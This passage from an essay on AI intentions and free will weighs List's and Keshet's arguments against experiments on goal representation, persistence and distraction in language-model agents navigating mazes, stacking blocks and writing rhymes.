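List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, is more willing to attribute actual intentions to AI systems. He proposes three conditions for free will. The system must act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, it must have alternative courses of action, and those states must be what makes the difference to what it does. A competent adult signing a contract meets these conditions, unlike a sleepwalker. List thinks we should accept that an AI system meets them if we have good explanatory reasons to describe it that way. He doesn't claim that any present system does, though he mentions a 2025 paper by Frank Martela that makes this claim for some agents built on language models.

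List doesn't think free will requires a system to be unpredictable, so he agrees with Keshet that randomness is irrelevant. But Keshet argues that a model doesn't act for reasons, since it only computes probabilities. List replies to arguments of this type by quoting Dennett, who describes a person as an assemblage of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If people can have intentions despite being made of mindless parts, such parts don't rule out intentions in a model.

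List's condition about making a difference is the most useful part of his proposal because researchers can test it. It is harder for a mere pattern of behaviour to satisfy, since it requires more than a description that predicts the behaviour. The planned rhyme meets it fairly well. The map in GPT-OSS-20B doesn't yet meet it, because altering the activity where the probes found the map didn't change the moves. Keshet could accept both results and still say that neither state means anything to the model. He would then need to say what else would show that a state meant something to it, because otherwise no experiment could satisfy his condition.

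### Ends, means, persistence and rivals

An intention represents an end, guides the choice of means, persists for a while, and excludes what conflicts with it. The evidence that language models represent ends is fairly good. The goal square of a maze can be roughly detected in GPT-OSS-20B's activity, and a rhyme word can be detected in a model's activity before it writes the line. The evidence that these representations guide the choice of means is good for the rhyme and incomplete for the maze. It is mixed for the models that stacked blocks, since one wrote down the right means and then didn't use them.

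Persistence is harder to judge. Everitt and colleagues asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks that always collapsed at a certain height, then let them give up or start again. Apart from the Gemini models, those that scored higher on the main tasks tended to rebuild more. This could be a sign of commitment, but the researchers note elsewhere that language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output. A model that keeps stacking blocks may be no more committed than a baby who keeps kicking out of habit. Announcing halfway through that nobody needed the tower any more would help to distinguish the two, because a model caught in a loop would carry on, while one that was building it for a reason should stop.

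The instructions also stay in the text the model is given, so it can reread the goal before every step. It may therefore seem to keep an aim in mind when the aim is only stored in the text. Relying on a written goal doesn't rule out intention, since people who use shopping lists still intend to buy what is on them. But a shopper who loses her list still knows that she went out to buy something. Researchers could delete the goal from the text once a model has started and see how long it continues to pursue that goal.

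The best evidence about rivals comes from Arghal and colleagues, who put keys in some of their mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learnt, from text about games, that keys mean progress.

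The useless key is rather like a bright toy beside the one a baby is reaching for. It attracted the model but didn't replace the goal, since the model still reached the goal in 99 per cent of runs in the maze without a door. An agent can stop for something else on the way and still intend to reach its goal. Taking the path with the key added no distance, so that choice is also compatible with being settled on the goal. A harder test would add the key only after the model had set off, and would allow too few moves to reach both the key and the goal.
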